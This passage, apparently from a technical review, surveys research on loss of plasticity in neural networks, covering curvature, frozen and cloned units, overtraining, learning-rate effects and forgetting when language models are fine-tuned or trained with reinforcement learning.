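In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested such explanations on the principle that if a quantity causes loss of plasticity, its correlation with that loss should have the same sign in every setting. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on games built from image datasets. In each game, the agent sees an image and chooses one of ten actions. The simplest game rewards it for choosing the action that matches the image's category. In other versions, the labels are random or only one category brings a reward. The agents learn partly from their own earlier predictions, so their targets keep shifting even when the images stay the same. Throughout training, the researchers recorded properties of each network and its score on the random-function probe described above.

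Every quantity examined correlated positively with loss of plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. Larger weights went with greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less on handwritten digits. The sign of the correlation also depended on the images for the rank of the weight matrices, and on the reward scheme for feature rank and the share of inactive units. Many of the correlations were weak or absent.

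Lyle and colleagues conclude that no single one of these properties accounts for loss of plasticity everywhere. This holds up better than their argument that a quantity can be ruled out as a cause if its correlation reverses sign, which goes too far if it means the quantity never matters. A cause that operates only under certain conditions would also produce mixed signs, and a unit whose gradient is always zero cannot learn, whatever the correlation across 128 agents.

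Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, reached a similar result by changing only the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Their networks memorised labels for 1,280 handwritten digits, and the labels changed at the start of each task. Networks with ReLU units lost plasticity. So did networks with leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative totals and therefore always pass some gradient. Their updates even grew larger as they got worse at learning. Networks with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, kept learning although their feature rank fell. (On the full set of digits, the tanh networks did lose plasticity.)

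They also tested the role of rank directly by adding a penalty that pushed a leaky ReLU network to keep its features varied. The rank rose between the fifth and tenth tasks, but so did the error. Prakash and colleagues later found that a rank penalty alone did not prevent loss of plasticity in any of their four benchmarks. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because they changed the suspected cause. Low rank may still do harm, but raising the rank isn't enough to prevent loss of plasticity.

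### Curvature

If none of these properties is sufficient, the cause may be the shape of the loss surface around the network's current weights. Lyle and colleagues found evidence of this in the learning curves of their probes. Curves from later checkpoints were shallower and more erratic, as though each step were less effective, but they did not level off early at a high loss.

Another of their experiments tested whether any movement away from a carefully chosen random start would do the same damage. It found that gradient descent left a network at a worse starting point for a new task than random steps did. Of two identical networks, one was trained by gradient descent on a changing task, while the other took random steps of the same length. The loss surface for a new task became sharper around both, but the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients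 for different examples also began to conflict, so that an improvement on one example made another worse.

Sharpness measures curvature only in the most curved direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has one eigenvalue for every parameter, and each measures the curvature in one direction. Lewandowski and colleagues proposed that plasticity depends on the number of curved directions. They estimated this number, the rank of the Hessian, at the start of each new task and found that it declined when plasticity did.

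Prakash and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2026 conference, explain why this number might matter. They analyse a simplified ReLU network in which the pattern of active units stays fixed and only the first layer learns. List the network's errors on all the training examples as one long vector r. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then turns r into

(I − ηG) r,

where I is the identity matrix and G records how similar the gradients of each pair of training outputs are. Each eigenvector of G is a pattern of errors that shrinks at its own rate. After K steps, a pattern with eigenvalue λ retains the fraction (1 − ηλ)^K of its original size.

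Take a learning rate of 0.01 and a budget of 1,000 steps. A pattern with λ = 1 shrinks to 0.00004 of its original size, so the network effectively learns it. A pattern with λ = 0.01 keeps 90%. Someone who wants patterns to shrink at least tenfold needs λ to be about 0.23 or more. In general, to shrink a pattern to a fraction γ, the threshold is

ε = (1 − γ^(1/K)) / η ≈ −ln γ / (ηK).

The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues above ε. Suppose the errors on a new task are spread evenly over 1,000 patterns and only 20 of these are fast. Then 98% of the squared error lies in patterns that keep more than a tenth of their size. The network will still fail the task when its budget runs out, unless its error was small at the start.

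Training for ten times as many steps would lower the threshold to 0.023. A higher learning rate would also lower it, but sharpness limits how high the rate can go. Gradient descent becomes unstable along any direction where ηλ exceeds 2, so a single very large eigenvalue forces a lower learning rate for every direction. This connects the two findings about curvature, because a few steep directions restrict the step size, and at that size the many nearly flat directions hardly move.

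In real networks, Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian's spectrum, the distribution of its eigenvalues, at the start of each task. On the ImageNet series, an ordinarily trained network had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at task 50. By task 300, nearly all had collapsed towards zero, leaving a few isolated large ones. They call this spectral collapse and report that it comes before the failures to learn. Tasks that began with a higher ε-rank generally ended with better test accuracy. The treatments that preserved plasticity, including some designed for other purposes, also preserved a broad spectrum.

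They also argue that the damage comes from what earlier training did to the weights, not from the new tasks themselves, at least when each task only shuffles the pixels of the same images. In an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, G is the same before and after the shuffle, so a fresh network would learn every version equally easily.

Even though collapse comes before failure, it may not be the cause. Growing weights or dead units might flatten the spectrum and separately hinder learning, and a treatment that repairs the spectrum also changes the weights and dead units. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim rests on experiments, not a proof, and they have no results for language models. The formula is also exact only for the simplified network. In a real network, G changes during training, so directions that begin flat may become useful later.

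### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

A low rank or a flat surface at the start of a task does not explain why training fails to rebuild more varied features when the new task needs them. Joudaki and colleagues argue that earlier training has led the network into a trap.

Their definition uses a manifold, which is a smooth surface inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. Let M be a manifold in the space of all parameter settings. M induces loss of plasticity if the gradient ∇L(θ) is tangent to M at every point θ on M. The gradient then points along the surface, so a network that follows it in infinitely small steps stays on M. A step of finite length could still leave a curved manifold but not a flat one, and the manifolds in their main theorem are flat. They are most interested in cases where the tangency comes from the network itself and holds for any data, because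 then training on a new task cannot move the network off M.

According to the theorem, a network can get trapped by frozen units, whose response has zero slope for all the inputs they receive, or by cloned units, which duplicate each other. Suppose two hidden units receive the same input with weight 1 and pass their outputs on with weight 0.5. For an input of 2, each unit outputs 2, and so does the network. If the target is 3, both incoming weights receive the same gradient, and so do both outgoing weights. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, both incoming weights become 1.1 and both outgoing weights become 0.7. The units are still identical and will remain so however long training continues, so together they can compute only what a single unit could.

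Earlier theory required clones to have identical weights, but Joudaki and colleagues prove that only the sums of their weights need to match. For example, if two cloned units feed two others, the weights into one can be 0.3 and 0.7 and the weights into the other 0.7 and 0.3. The weights into each receiving unit and out of each sending unit sum to 1, so each pair stays matched as long as the rest of the network meets the same condition. Momentum and Adam do not break this symmetry, but weight decay can.

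The definition requires a network to stay on the manifold during training, but it doesn't measure how much this limits learning. A network with one frozen unit among 10,000 lies on such a manifold and may learn almost as well as before. Even the whole parameter space meets the tangency condition, although it excludes nothing. The loss of plasticity depends on how many directions the manifold removes and whether the new task needs them.

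Exact clones are also fragile. Joudaki and colleagues report that these manifolds are often unstable, so a small disturbance can start to move a network off them. When they deliberately created clones by widening simple networks, a single step with about 1% gradient noise began to separate them. Vision transformers, a larger type of image model, also left the manifold but stayed close to it. Random dropout of units during training can separate clones too.

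### A worked example of a frozen unit

Consider a ReLU unit with a single input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −10. Its total is

z = 2x − 10,

and its output is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, z lies between −10 and −8. The output is always zero and so is its slope. The gradient for the weight is the error signal from later layers, times this slope, times the input. The gradient for the bias is the same without the input. Both are zero for every possible image, so gradient descent never changes the unit, however wrong the network's answers are.

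New labels or shuffled pixels would not switch the unit on, because the brightness values would still lie between 0 and 1. Shrinking the weight and the bias by the same percentage, as some forms of weight decay do, would not help either. The unit switches on at x = 5, where 2x equals 10, and that point stays the same when both numbers shrink in proportion.

An input of 6 gives z = 2, so the unit outputs 2, its slope is 1, and gradients flow again. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that a frozen unit is saturated "for all finite inputs encountered", because 6 is outside the range the unit had encountered. A new domain can therefore revive the unit, but only if some of its inputs exceed 5.

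A revived unit may still not become useful. Suppose the error signal is −1, meaning that a larger output would reduce the loss, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on the input of 6 raises the weight to 2.6 and the bias to −9.9. The unit now responds to inputs above about 3.8, but it is still silent on the old images. It would need 12 such steps in total to respond to a brightness of 1. If the error signal were +1 instead, a single step would lower the weight to 1.4 and the bias to −10.1. An input of 6 would then give a total of −1.7, so the unit would be silent on that input too.

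A unit deeper in a network gets its inputs from earlier layers that are still learning, so those inputs may eventually exceed 5 even if the images never change. A silent unit in a checkpoint is therefore known only to have been silent on the data so far. The theorem requires the unit to stay saturated on all later inputs, which no single checkpoint can establish. So a count of dead units on old data may also overstate the loss of plasticity in a very different domain.

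Frozen units are probably a smaller problem for language models. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* cites work suggesting that transformers, which nearly all large language models use, mostly avoid dying units. Their activation functions are smooth, without the ReLU's flat region, and normalisation layers keep re-centring the signals.

### Does good learning lead into the trap?

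Joudaki and colleagues also claim that the properties that help a network generalise on one task drive it towards these manifolds. Late in training, a classifier tends to represent all images of a category in nearly the same way, so its features occupy only a few directions. This compression discards irrelevant detail, but it also makes units redundant, and therefore nearly clones of one another.

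Their mathematical argument concerns what a nonlinear layer does to the correlations between features. For two features with correlation c, one measure of effective rank is

2 / (1 + c²).

Two uncorrelated features have a rank of 2, two perfectly correlated ones have a rank of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6. Joudaki and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, a nonlinear activation function never lowers this rank, and raises it whenever some correlations lie strictly between 0 and 1 in size. If the rank has stopped rising, every correlation must therefore be 0, 1 or −1, so any two features are either uncorrelated or copies of each other, possibly with the sign flipped.

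On this account, compression produces clones, while frozen units come from pressure to diversify the features. A more negative bias makes a ReLU layer better at separating correlated features, so this pressure can lower biases until some units stop activating.

The theorem about rank describes one pass through a layer, not the course of training. Inferring from a settled rank that training leads networks into traps is an interpretation, and it needs experimental support. To test it, Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of image network on 40 tasks of five categories each. As training accuracy fell, dead or duplicate units (depending on the architecture) multiplied and the effective rank declined. This fits their account, but the same kind of correlation reversed between settings in experiments by Lyle and colleagues. A better test would vary how strongly a network compresses its features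 on the first task, hold its accuracy on that task constant, and measure how fast it learns the second.

### Are abrupt switches to blame?

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, by changing the labels of every image or moving every pixel at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* argues that this abruptness causes much of the observed loss of plasticity, and that real environments rarely change this way. The meaning of a word such as "sick", for example, shifts over years while the old and new senses coexist.

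To test the idea, the study inserted intermediate stages between tasks. For random labels, it gradually changed each old label to an even spread over all categories, then to the new label. For shuffled pixels, it blended the old and new versions of each image. A more general method, task sampling, replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones. A step size of 0.02 divided each transition into 50 increments, while a step size of 1 gave the usual abrupt switch.

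When tasks switched abruptly, the training accuracy of a small network memorising random labels for handwritten digits fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks. Gradual transitions prevented most of this loss, with a minor decline after about task 35. With abrupt changes, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on the digits and about 12 in the language model's cipher series. A step size of 0.5 reduced the damage, and a finer step of 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. The loss surface also stayed less sharp during gradual change.

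This is good evidence that the standard benchmarks exaggerate the problem for slowly changing settings, but it does not quite show that the gradual change itself helps. Fading labels into an even spread also lowers the network's confidence in its old answers, and that alone might help it learn new ones. This explanation works less well for task sampling, where every training label belongs to one of the two tasks.

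The study's theory makes the strong assumptions that the loss surface is smooth, that the network begins in a bowl where the loss curves upward in every direction (local strong convexity), and that each small change in the task acts like a slight stretching or rotation of the surface. Under these conditions, the bottom of the bowl moves only a little with each change, and gradient descent can follow it if its steps are small enough. A long series of small changes can therefore carry the network to a very different task.

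But stretching or rotating a surface doesn't change how low its lowest point is. The theory therefore assumes that the new task has a solution just as good as the old one, and that following the same bowl leads to it. Large networks also rarely sit in true bowls, because the loss usually stays the same along many directions, and a network with a collapsed spectrum has even more of these flat directions. The proof shows that gradual change can preserve plasticity, but it doesn't establish that this will happen in a realistic network.

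Other evidence suggests that abrupt changes are only part of the explanation. The walking robot lost its ability to learn even when the friction never changed. Dohare and colleagues also showed that the loss is general, using a problem they call Slowly-Changing Regression. The traps that Joudaki and colleagues describe do not depend on how fast a task changes. Once a unit has frozen, or two units have become exact clones, slow transitions provide no more gradient to release them than abrupt ones, unless they bring inputs that reactivate the frozen unit.

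Fine-tuning usually switches the data abruptly, for example from broad web text to legal contracts, so the objection about slow change gives little reassurance. The number of switches is a more relevant difference. The ImageNet networks went through 2,000 tasks, whereas a language model typically goes through one very long round of pretraining and then a few rounds of fine-tuning. If such a model loses plasticity, most of the loss would have to build up during pretraining.

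## Do language models become harder to adapt the longer they are trained?

They can, in two different ways. After very long training, some small models learn a new language slightly more slowly. Others learn a fine-tuning dataset readily but lose more of their earlier abilities the longer they were pretrained. The experiments used models of at most about eight billion parameters and included no frontier systems.

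### Slower learning of a new language

The multilingual experiment in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* is the most direct test of pretraining. It used eight GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then repeated the cycle. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. To test adaptability, the experimenters repeatedly trained disposable copies of each model on Vietnamese. They reset the optimiser at every change of language, so its stale running averages cannot explain the results.

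Every model eventually got worse at the Vietnamese probe. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to decline right after the first cycle, but the one with 83 million improved until the seventh. The larger models benefited at first from what they had learned in other languages. This lowered the area under the validation-loss curve (AUC) by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest.

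These effects are only about a percent. For comparison, the 5-million-parameter model's AUC on Vietnamese was about 7% higher than the 12-million-parameter model's. A model just past its turning point also still does better on the probe than it did after its first cycle. But the turning point is where the losses begin to outweigh the gains from related languages, so the ability to learn may have started to decline earlier.

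The three models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese when they were trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages instead of one language at a time. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first probe result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of mixing, because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens in one case and after 40 billion in the other. The decline under constant mixing partly answers the objection that abrupt task changes cause loss of plasticity, at least for very small models.

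The experimenters also looked for a cause inside the networks and found no single one:

- The weights tended to grow, but in the 53-million-parameter model they grew while the probe results were still improving. In the 106-million one they shrank for twelve cycles after the decline had begun.
- Dormant units built up in both of those models, mostly in one layer. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three, and its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.
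- Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each position in a text draws on earlier ones, also changed. Some came to spread their attention almost evenly, and others fixed on very few positions. Evenly spread heads multiplied before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model but after it in the 12-million one.

Because these models use a smooth activation function, a dormant unit contributes little but is not necessarily stuck.

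### How far does the scaling law reach?

To estimate when each model began to decline, the experimenters smoothed its probe results and took the lowest point. This came at task 6 for the smallest model and task 118 for the largest, where a task is 5 billion tokens of one language. They then fitted a power law to the eight models:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T is the number of tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters, again without the token table.

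For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 138 million, which gives roughly 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

Because the exponent is less than 1, the onset grows more slowly than the model. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the onset by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. Larger models can therefore train on more tokens before they decline, but on fewer tokens per parameter:

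| Parameters | Tasks before onset | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 | 40 billion | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 54 | 270 billion | 2,700 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Some widely used models would already be past this point if the law held for them. Meta trained its open model Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the onset predicted by the law for a model with 8 billion parameters is about 10 trillion tokens.

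The measurements are less regular than the table. The onset came after about 6,100 tokens per parameter in the smallest model, 2,500 in the next, 5,000 in the 53-million-parameter model and 1,900 in the largest. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is within two standard errors of 1, which would mean that the onset in tokens per parameter does not fall as models grow. The experimenters also gave the larger models lower learning rates, as is usual, and the smaller steps may explain some of the delay.

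The predictions become less certain as model size moves further beyond the range tested. A model with 1 billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest one tested, and a model with 7 billion is 22 times the size. If the exponent is raised or lowered by one standard error, with the fitted curve still passing through the middle of the data, the prediction ranges from 1.3 to 2.5 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and from about 5 to 15 trillion for 7 billion. A straight-line fit, which matches the eight points almost as well, gives 12.6 trillion for the larger model.

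The law is a rough guide for models with 1 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it supports little more than the claim that the decline would start later. It also does not predict how much plasticity a model loses once the decline starts. A large model could lose only a percent over the next several trillion tokens.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuned models

Small models are cheap to run, so developers have a practical reason to train them for a long time. According to a 2022 analysis, training on about 20 tokens per parameter uses computation most efficiently, but the open model OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter.

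Springer and colleagues tested how longer pretraining affects fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training assistants, using the learning rate that worked best for that checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were better. After it, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

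Catastrophic overtraining means that pretraining a model beyond some point makes it perform worse after a later modification. The term overstates a drop of 2–3%, which is not a collapse in the strict sense.

Fine-tuning the same checkpoints to answer questions about images gave a different pattern. Performance on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, but the later checkpoints lost more of their old abilities. On a test of physical common sense, the longer-trained model lost so much that it ended up worse than the model with less pretraining.

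The same procedures produced no overtraining effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may still be susceptible. The effect began in OLMo-1B at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, whereas the larger model had been trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the onset grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

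To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and ran the noise test described earlier. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, which they call progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster than this damage grew, so even the noisy copies got better. Later, the damage grew faster, and the noisy copies got worse. This reversal came sooner with more noise.

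Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task helped but did not always prevent the damage. Even with the best rates, very long pretraining made the 30-million-parameter models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, and worse at the new task on two.

### Why more knowledge can mean more damage

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified network of two linear layers. It learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But once the network relies on that feature, noise in the weights can distort it. For layers of width d and noise with variance γ² in each weight, the expected damage is 2dγ²σ. The net effect of learning the feature on the noisy network's loss is therefore

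(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Suppose that 2dγ² is 1 and the features have strengths of 3, 2 and 0.5. Learning the first changes the loss by (1 − 3) × 3 = −6, and learning the second changes it by (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. Learning the third, which is the weakest, raises the loss by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. Without noise, learning any of the three would lower the loss.

In this simplified network, fine-tuning can adjust only the features that the network learned in pretraining. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 0.5 for the old task and 1.5 for the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at zero during fine-tuning, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the old task's loss and 1.5² = 2.25 to the new one's. If pretraining continues until the network has learned the feature, fine-tuning can raise its strength to 1.5. The feature then adds nothing to the new task's loss, but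 it adds (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1 to the old task's.

This example shows how longer pretraining can make a network better at learning a new task and worse at keeping the old one. Its restriction is too strict, though, because real networks can develop new features during fine-tuning.

### Does the falling learning rate cause it?

As OLMo-1B's pretraining went on, its learning rate fell. Rofin and colleagues argue that this fall is responsible for much of the extra forgetting.

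Their explanation starts from the stability limit described earlier, which for plain gradient descent is a sharpness of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Training tends to raise sharpness to about that level and keep it there. Reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the limit from 2,000 to 20,000, so the network can settle in a much sharper region. A fine-tuning step that did little harm before may then do a lot. The rule is less certain for language models, which train with optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter.

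The study's best evidence is the timing of the change. Developers trained the open models SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and increased steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, forgetting should also have grown during the long constant phase.

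This is not a controlled experiment, and Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. Developers often also change the training data near the end of pretraining, which could contribute to the jump. A better test would start from the same checkpoint, use the same data, and vary only the schedule.

Their account also helps explain why models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had forgotten more in their test at equal fine-tuning loss. They measured how far the main directions in the network's internal representations had rotated from those of the original model. At any given fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates had caused more rotation.

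The reason seems to lie in what each step achieves. When the learning rate rises, the rotation per step grows roughly in proportion, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. For example, suppose a small step rotates the representations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 0.1, while a step three times as large rotates them by 3 units and lowers the loss by only 0.2. To lower the loss by 1, the model needs ten small steps, with a total rotation of 10, or five large ones, with a total of 15. Both end at the same fine-tuning loss, but the second has moved further from the representations that supported its old abilities. (The sum assumes that the rotations add up, which real ones need not do exactly.)

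Later checkpoints, which were sharper, behaved like models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. A rate that is low enough for an early checkpoint may therefore be too high for a later one, and lowering it may be part of the remedy.

In controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, all the small models finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more data were still more sensitive. The final learning rate therefore cannot be the whole explanation. However, a longer run with a gradually falling rate also spends more steps at low rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow. To separate this effect from that of training length, researchers would have to train models at a constant rate for different lengths of time and then lower the rate over the same number of steps.

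*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo-1B checkpoints in which longer pretraining did less damage when fine-tuning switched to instruction data gradually instead of suddenly. Mixing in some pretraining data throughout fine-tuning also helped. Some of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found therefore comes from the fine-tuning method, not only from the checkpoint.

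### Slower to learn or quicker to change?

The multilingual experiment suggests that long training makes a model less able to learn. Rofin and colleagues describe longer-trained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, and they call this a shift towards plasticity. These claims conflict only if the two groups measured the same thing, and they did not:

| Experiment | New task, after longer pretraining | Old abilities, after longer pretraining |
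|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese probe | Slower learning, after an initial improvement in larger models | Not measured |
| OLMo-1B, instructions | Up to 3% worse | About 2% worse on science questions |
| OLMo-1B, images | Continued improvement | Greater losses |
| Rofin and colleagues | No results on unseen examples | Greater losses at high fine-tuning rates |

The Vietnamese probe measures only how fast a model learns, while Rofin and colleagues measure how much a model changes and what it loses. A model can change a lot with each step of fine-tuning and still learn the new task slowly. The working definition of plasticity counts only learning, so what Rofin and colleagues describe is better called sensitivity, or low stability, unless performance on unseen examples of the new task also improves.

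The learning-rate explanation does not apply to the multilingual results, because in that experiment the rate rose briefly at the start of training on each language and then stayed constant. The slower learning must have another cause, which nobody has yet identified.

A single model may both lose old abilities and struggle to learn new ones. Prakash and colleagues describe a loss surface with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones. On such a surface, fine-tuning could disturb old abilities along the steep directions while making little progress along the flat ones. This would fit the instruction-tuning results for OLMo-1B, where both kinds of performance fell, but it is only a hypothesis for language models. Testing it would require running a probe like the Vietnamese one and a retention test on the same checkpoints, and measuring the loss curvature at each checkpoint.

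The scaling law predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model's learning speed will start to decline at 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to the roughly 2.5 trillion at which the overtraining effect appeared in OLMo-1B. This similarity does not establish a common cause, because the prediction concerns learning speed under a constant learning rate, while the overtraining effect is a drop in fine-tuned performance after pretraining with a falling rate.

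### When reinforcement learning follows too much imitation

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model in at least two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning. A model could therefore lose plasticity in the first stage and be harder to adapt in the second.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with EvoLM-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on mathematical examples for 2 passes through the data and another for 32, then trained both with the same reinforcement learning.

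| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the supervised examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the next-token predictions | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after it | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The copy with more supervised training scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning but then gained 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the other copy. Anyone choosing between them by their earlier scores would have picked the one that ended up worse.

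Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a value of 0.024 means that the model almost always puts nearly all its probability on one token. This matters because GRPO, the training algorithm used, learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, eight in this experiment. When all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The smaller gain may therefore reflect a lack of variety in the model's answers rather than weights that have become hard to train. Giving both copies the same new set of correct answers to imitate could separate these explanations. If they learned equally well, the lack of variety would be the main problem.

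Some evidence does suggest that the weights are part of the problem. The heavily trained copy had larger gradients throughout reinforcement learning, yet its parameters moved less. This can happen when successive gradients point in conflicting directions or when the optimiser scales down large ones. When Liu and colleagues moved the copy's weights halfway back towards the base model before reinforcement learning, its final average rose from 14.9 to 17.0. This supports the view that too much movement during supervised fine-tuning caused part of the problem, although moving the weights back also made the model's answers more varied.

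The researchers chose an extreme recipe, thirty-two passes without any reduction in the learning rate, to make the effect visible. Results were less clear for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained to handle simulated customer-service requests using software tools. After reinforcement learning, the heavily fine-tuned version scored 70.3 on retail tasks, against 78.3 for the moderately fine-tuned one, but it did better on airline tasks, with 19.9 against 16.1. Too much imitation can leave a model worse placed for reinforcement learning, but the evidence does not yet show how common this is under ordinary training recipes.

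### Does reinforcement learning change the model much at all?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that models rely heavily on what they learned first. They call this primacy bias and study it in reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

To measure how much such training changes a model, they compared fine-tuned models with a linear approximation, which uses the slopes of the base model's outputs to predict the effect of the parameter changes. If the approximation is accurate, training has mostly adjusted how the model uses its existing features; if not, the features themselves have probably changed. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the approximation's predictions differed from the fine-tuned model's by 0.04 to 0.13 on a standard measure of distance between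 probability distributions. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the differences were 12.7 and 17.9. Internal representations also rotated much less under reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of models in this comparison had different training data and different amounts of training. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so these results show that the reinforcement-learning runs stayed close to their starting points, not that the models were unable to move further. The results also mean that small parameter changes, which Liu and colleagues treat as a symptom of lost plasticity, are normal in this kind of training. A model that improves less than a comparable checkpoint is better evidence of lost plasticity.

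Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of early learning more directly in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on an uneven mixture of digits, in which the most common digit made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest under 3%, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to master the rare digits, and the fewer of its parameters changed. These results show that early data can hold back later learning. They don't show that longer pretraining makes this worse, because the experiment didn't vary the length of training.

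For language models, they measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training can therefore raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, if the model becomes more reliable on easy problems but stops finding its rare solutions to hard ones.

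They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on easy problems, hard problems or the full set. After 512 steps on the easy problems, coverage had fallen by 1.8 to 4.7 percentage points on all three test sets. Training on the hard problems changed coverage by only about one point, up or down. When training on the hard problems continued for up to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to fail, and the model solved more and more problems that the base model had failed to solve. But it also lost the ability to solve some of the easier ones, and its overall coverage fell.

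## What is lost when a model is fine-tuned?

How much a language model forgets during fine-tuning depends heavily on how it is trained. In several experiments, researchers used different methods to train two copies of a model on the same new task. Both copies learned the task about equally well, but one kept nearly all its earlier abilities while the other lost many. Models tend to get worse at writing code, solving math problems and refusing harmful requests before they get worse at answering multiple-choice questions. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

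### How far can the parameters move?

Chen and colleagues moved the parameters of finished models and tested what still worked. They used three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Starting from a model's parameters θ, they tested a series of points

θ + αδ,

where δ is a direction and α sets the distance. At each point, they scored general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests.

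As described earlier, the direction could be random, the one taken by fine-tuning, or the most harmful one they could find.

Along a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics and general-knowledge scores stayed at exactly 0.84 and 0.76 until α reached 0.0015. The safety score stayed at its maximum until 0.001. Coding was less stable:

| α, in thousandths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
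| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

The model's coding score fell quickly at the edge of the basin, but not all at once. The model had lost a sixth of its score at a distance of 0.004, about half at 0.005, and all of it by 0.006. Increasing the distance by 10%, from 0.005 to 0.0055, removed three quarters of the score that remained.

The width of a basin depends on the ability, the model and the model's size. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for refusals was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the basin for coding was narrower. In the Mistral model, the basin for refusals was much narrower, so the same amount of noise could make one model lose its coding ability and another its refusals. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the performance of the 0.5-billion-parameter model declined smoothly, with hardly any basin, while the basin of the 32-billion-parameter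 model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one.

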